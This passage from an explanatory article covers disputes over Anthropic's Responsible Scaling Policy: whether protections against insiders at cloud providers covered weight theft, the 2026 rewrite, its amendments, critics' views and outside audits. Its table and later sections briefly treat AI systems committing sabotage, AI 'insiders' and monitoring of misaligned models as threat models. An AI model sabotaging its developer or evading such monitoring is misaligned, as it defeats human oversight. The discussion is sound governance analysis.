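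It also remained unclear who at the providers had authorized access. Habryka was surprised that anyone did. If the list included top executives, the people with the strongest motive would be exempt. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an exempt person as a security incident. But the policy has no rule for Habryka's case, in which an executive who may be exempt gives orders to a team that is not.

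### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under Anthropic's policy, the company follows the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO where the text is "unintentionally ambiguous", and aims to clarify it in the next update. This makes a breach very hard to establish when the wording is open to dispute, because a senior executive can decide what it required after a critic has complained.

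But neither Clinton nor Karnofsky held either post, and neither mentioned a ruling. Habryka was reluctant to call the passage ambiguous. He had not met anyone outside Anthropic who found Karnofsky's reading natural, and he was inclined to call it wrong. He had also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, whose answers matched his view, though a chatbot's reading of a contested footnote is weak evidence. Even a formal ruling for Anthropic would have shown only how the company meant to apply the text, not what the public could reasonably have understood by it.

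The policy also requires Anthropic to document how each model under the ASL-3 Security Standard meets its criteria, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major deployment partnerships for consistency with the policy. If Anthropic followed these rules, it had a written explanation of why Claude's weights were safe enough at Amazon and Google, and the officer had reviewed the Microsoft agreement.

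The public has much less detail. In its May report, Anthropic lists the controls that partners must apply, including audit logs, penetration testing and separation of systems, but does not explain whether these would protect against a provider's own management. The full documentation might settle that question, but Habryka accepted that publishing such details could help attackers. Anthropic could avoid most of this problem by showing the documentation to an independent auditor who could judge whether the protections were adequate, but the outside review it had promised did not include such a judgment.

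### How likely a theft was

In the thread, Habryka estimated a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of this kind of work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights within the next year. He was 75% confident that a neutral judge acceptable to both sides would prefer his interpretation of the policy to Karnofsky's. None of these figures is an estimate of the probability that Anthropic was in breach.

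On X, the entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that the scenario was absurd. Hodak wrote that stealing the weights would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed anything it could gain. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely and looked like a bad bet at the time, but thought this could change within months. He imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights made Microsoft ten percentage points more likely to have it, and that the company saw less than a 10% chance of getting caught. On those numbers, the theft would add about 3% to Microsoft's expected value and would be profitable if exposure cost the company less than about 30% of its value. The calculation leaves out the prison terms. Habryka responded to that objection by citing Volkswagen, whose managers had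 cheated on emissions tests with, he thought, much less to gain.

A low probability of theft matters a great deal to how dangerous Anthropic's arrangement was, but much less to whether it met the security standard. Anthropic had promised protection against certain kinds of attacker and did not limit that promise to attackers with a strong motive. As Habryka noted, an AI developer or a large technology company has far more use for Claude's weights than a carmaker does, so it would be odd to read a promise about corporate espionage as excluding three of the most likely culprits.

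### What Habryka wanted

Habryka wrote that he did not think Anthropic's choice was "that reckless", and was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He argued that if rivals can easily steal a model, companies may hesitate to spend $100 billion training one, which could slow the race between them. Weak security might also let outsiders inspect a dangerous model developed in secret. He called this a terrible substitute for real auditing, but did not expect anything better soon.

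Habryka had long considered Anthropic's security commitments "unrealistically aggressive", and said that people around the company had defended them when he told them so. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" after Anthropic replaced it in 2026. In November he cared about "the RSP meaning anything at all". He believed that it was of little use in predicting what Anthropic would do, and wanted this to be common knowledge so that people would work on forms of governance that do not depend on companies keeping their promises.

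He therefore proposed that Anthropic change the text, not the data centers. His first choice was an explicit exception for major compute providers. Failing that, Anthropic could use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the term. He did not think this one mistake should change anyone's view of the company very much. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. More broadly, he concluded from the dispute that a policy this detailed was probably a bad idea, because nobody could be confident in advance which measures would do most to reduce the risk.

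## 2026: the rewritten policy and whether such policies are kept

In November Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision. He had already been pushing for a much larger change for most of a year. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, whose development he had led.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains two sets of safeguards for each dangerous ability. The company plans to apply the first set whatever its competitors do. The second contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

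| Ability or situation | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
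| A model can significantly help expert-backed teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Security Level 4 |
| AI systems have enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
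| A model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Research new security methods, log and analyze critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings | A strong argument that neither top-tier states, the developer's own insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

Security Level 4 is meant to prevent states from stealing model weights. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously treated this as its own future obligation, which it called the ASL-4 Security Standard.

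The rewritten policy replaced the 2023 promise to pause with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it does not yet match them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

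Neither condition for a delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic was most worried about. Williams and Freund describe the change as a lower starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not follow, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it is far ahead.

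### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, who took charge of the policy in 2024, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

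In its announcement, Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but the ambiguous results gave it a weak case, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

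Anthropic also thought that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It considered defining ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more candid about the pressures inside the company. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He knew of no plausible way to protect model weights from states by then without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting it about as severely. He thought that declaring a threshold crossed would greatly damage Anthropic and do little to benefit the public. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable decisions.

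This is a good reason to change the policy, but it also weakens the case for trusting the company's assessments under the old one. Only Anthropic judged whether a threshold had been crossed, and a company has a motive not to reach that finding if it would then have to stop selling its product.

Karnofsky wrote that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others raced ahead. He hoped instead that public goals would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators practices to copy. He acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression of a binding promise to pause.

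### The critics' answer

Habryka agreed with dropping the old policy. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, collected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka said the policy "should have never been published, given what Anthropic is trying to do". He thought the company should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but that the policy would be an odd reason to do so, because it would look as though Anthropic had accidentally made a promise that forced it out of the race and now wanted to hold back everyone else.

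He still wanted Anthropic held accountable for breaking its promises. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that some had said it was ready to pause if it could not keep out state-backed hackers. He also cited a 2023 exchange in which Hubinger called the conditions for a pause "very clear" and accused a critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been describing what the conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change.

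Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the Hubinger quotation was a bad example but accepted much of the complaint. He wrote that the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he included himself among those who had acted poorly. He also said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. So Anthropic was still publicly amending the old promises while people inside the company discussed replacing them.

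Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he thought it had broken promises people relied on, and that its new ones were only statements of intent. He and Karnofsky disagreed most sharply about the role of embarrassment. Karnofsky expected the new goals to motivate staff partly because missing a public target would embarrass the company, but he also complained that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonorable. Mowshowitz replied that this anger was what had enforced the old commitments.

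Mowshowitz has a point, since the fear of embarrassment does little to hold a company to its targets if it can lower them without criticism. Anthropic partly addressed this by saying it would try not to weaken goals just because it could not meet them. It publishes those goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months, including some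 models it uses only internally. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the new reporting too, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

### What became of the disputed promises

Anthropic gave up on defining ASL-4, the subject of Lovely's complaint. It now uses AI Safety Levels only for the safeguards on existing models. For future abilities, it considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. This lets it adopt better safeguards as they appear, but leaves outsiders with less to check.

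The ASL-3 protections remain, and Anthropic promises that any replacements will be at least as robust. But the new policy no longer lists the attackers those protections must stop, and it omits the phrase "corporate espionage teams", on which Habryka had based his argument. For the threshold that used to require ASL-3 security, Anthropic now recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of model weights. This is close to what Karnofsky defended as sufficient in November, and to Anthropic's earlier description of its weaker ASL-2 standard.

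Neither version 3.0 nor Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines an insider or mentions compute providers. Both use "insiders" for AI systems as well as people. In the passage closest to Habryka's case, on models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime should not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. That could excuse Anthropic from defending against Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but only under such a regime, which does not yet exist.

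Karnofsky clarified part of the earlier dispute by writing that Anthropic's own staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was meant to achieve. Some thought even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not require protection against such employees. He believed Anthropic probably met this less demanding standard even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

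This lends some support to Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025 because it could not meet the earlier one, but it does not settle whether the company ever breached the policy. If the staff who had to carry out the policy did not agree on what it required, outsiders had little chance of checking whether the company had complied with it.

### The later versions

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. In version 3.1, on April 2, it clarified that it might pause even where the policy did not require it to. It also reported that it had met two Roadmap goals, including one to launch ambitious research projects on security. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over outside reviews.

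In version 3.3, on May 26, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It raised the capability a model must have, from giving significant help to standing in for scarce, world-leading experts. But it lowered the harm the weapons must be able to cause, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable to it.

The most recent version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. In February, Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and said these employees could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It must also disclose that it has redacted the public version.

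The same update narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, even if research is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Crossing the threshold is one of the conditions for a compulsory outside review.

### Greenblatt's forecast and Anthropic's record

In May 2025, in the discussion of his complaint about insiders, Greenblatt predicted how Anthropic would behave if it could not meet its own standards. He expected its leaders to do what they thought best by maneuvering within the rules, editing them in defensible ways, or openly loosening them and pointing to other companies' weaker precautions. He did not expect clear, deliberate violations of procedure. He thought the policy might eventually include transparency commitments with some force.

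This was a good forecast. Version 3.0 openly loosened the policy, which Anthropic justified by the conduct of competitors, and added new reporting duties. The forecast differed from events in one detail, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in advance instead of invoking the old policy's exception for dangerous competitors. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause. By April 2026, the chance was near zero on a prediction market that Habryka had set up on the question.

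There is evidence that Anthropic took the policy seriously while it was in force. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards, and in 2024 it disclosed four small lapses. Karnofsky says Anthropic would not have reached its level of jailbreak resistance without the policy, because the work required many departments to cooperate on something that was not their priority. When staff considered loosening a safeguard, he wrote, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next public report. He is not a neutral source, but he also acknowledged that the security standard had produced mixed results and might have drawn effort away from more basic protections.

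The evidence on the other side is mostly about timing. Anthropic dropped its promise on ASL-4 evaluations seven weeks before it launched a model under ASL-3, and excluded sophisticated insiders eight days before the launch. In a less noticed case, Anthropic reported on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the accompanying obligation to make a written case about misaligned models.

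Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models when version 3.0 of the policy made such reporting a regular requirement. These reports cover some of what the earlier policy would have required, but Anthropic now has to describe the risk rather than argue that it has reduced the risk enough.

Anthropic also documented the largest change less thoroughly than the small ones. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, and Anthropic published no redline. Williams and Freund pointed out that the AI R&D-4 obligation was gone and that the policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, neither of which the announcement mentioned.

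Thomas maintained that Anthropic does what its published policy says at any given time, but agreed that its record looks bad if people take its commitments to be permanent. That seems to describe the public evidence fairly, though nobody outside the company has been able to check the part about security.

### How other companies compare

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government, beginning in 2023. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

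The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Anthropic was among the top six, all of which scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 received no points on it. The other five, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned just over half the available points on average.

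These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The study also ended before Anthropic applied ASL-3 and did not examine the companies' own safety policies.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the content of those policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but did not assess whether companies followed them. They found many of the commitments too vague to check. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited and that no standardized audits exist. So there is not yet good evidence on whether Anthropic keeps to its safety policy better or worse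 than its competitors keep to theirs.

### Outside checks

Anthropic still promises a yearly third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy requires a fuller outside review, which covers the company's reasoning and its risk estimate, only if a Risk Report includes a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions. When Anthropic released version 3.0, it said none of its models yet required this fuller review.

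Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand such a review at any time, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers may publish their criticism but cannot stop a release. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Williams and Freund note that the law also calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic could therefore break a promise in its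 Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily breaking the law.
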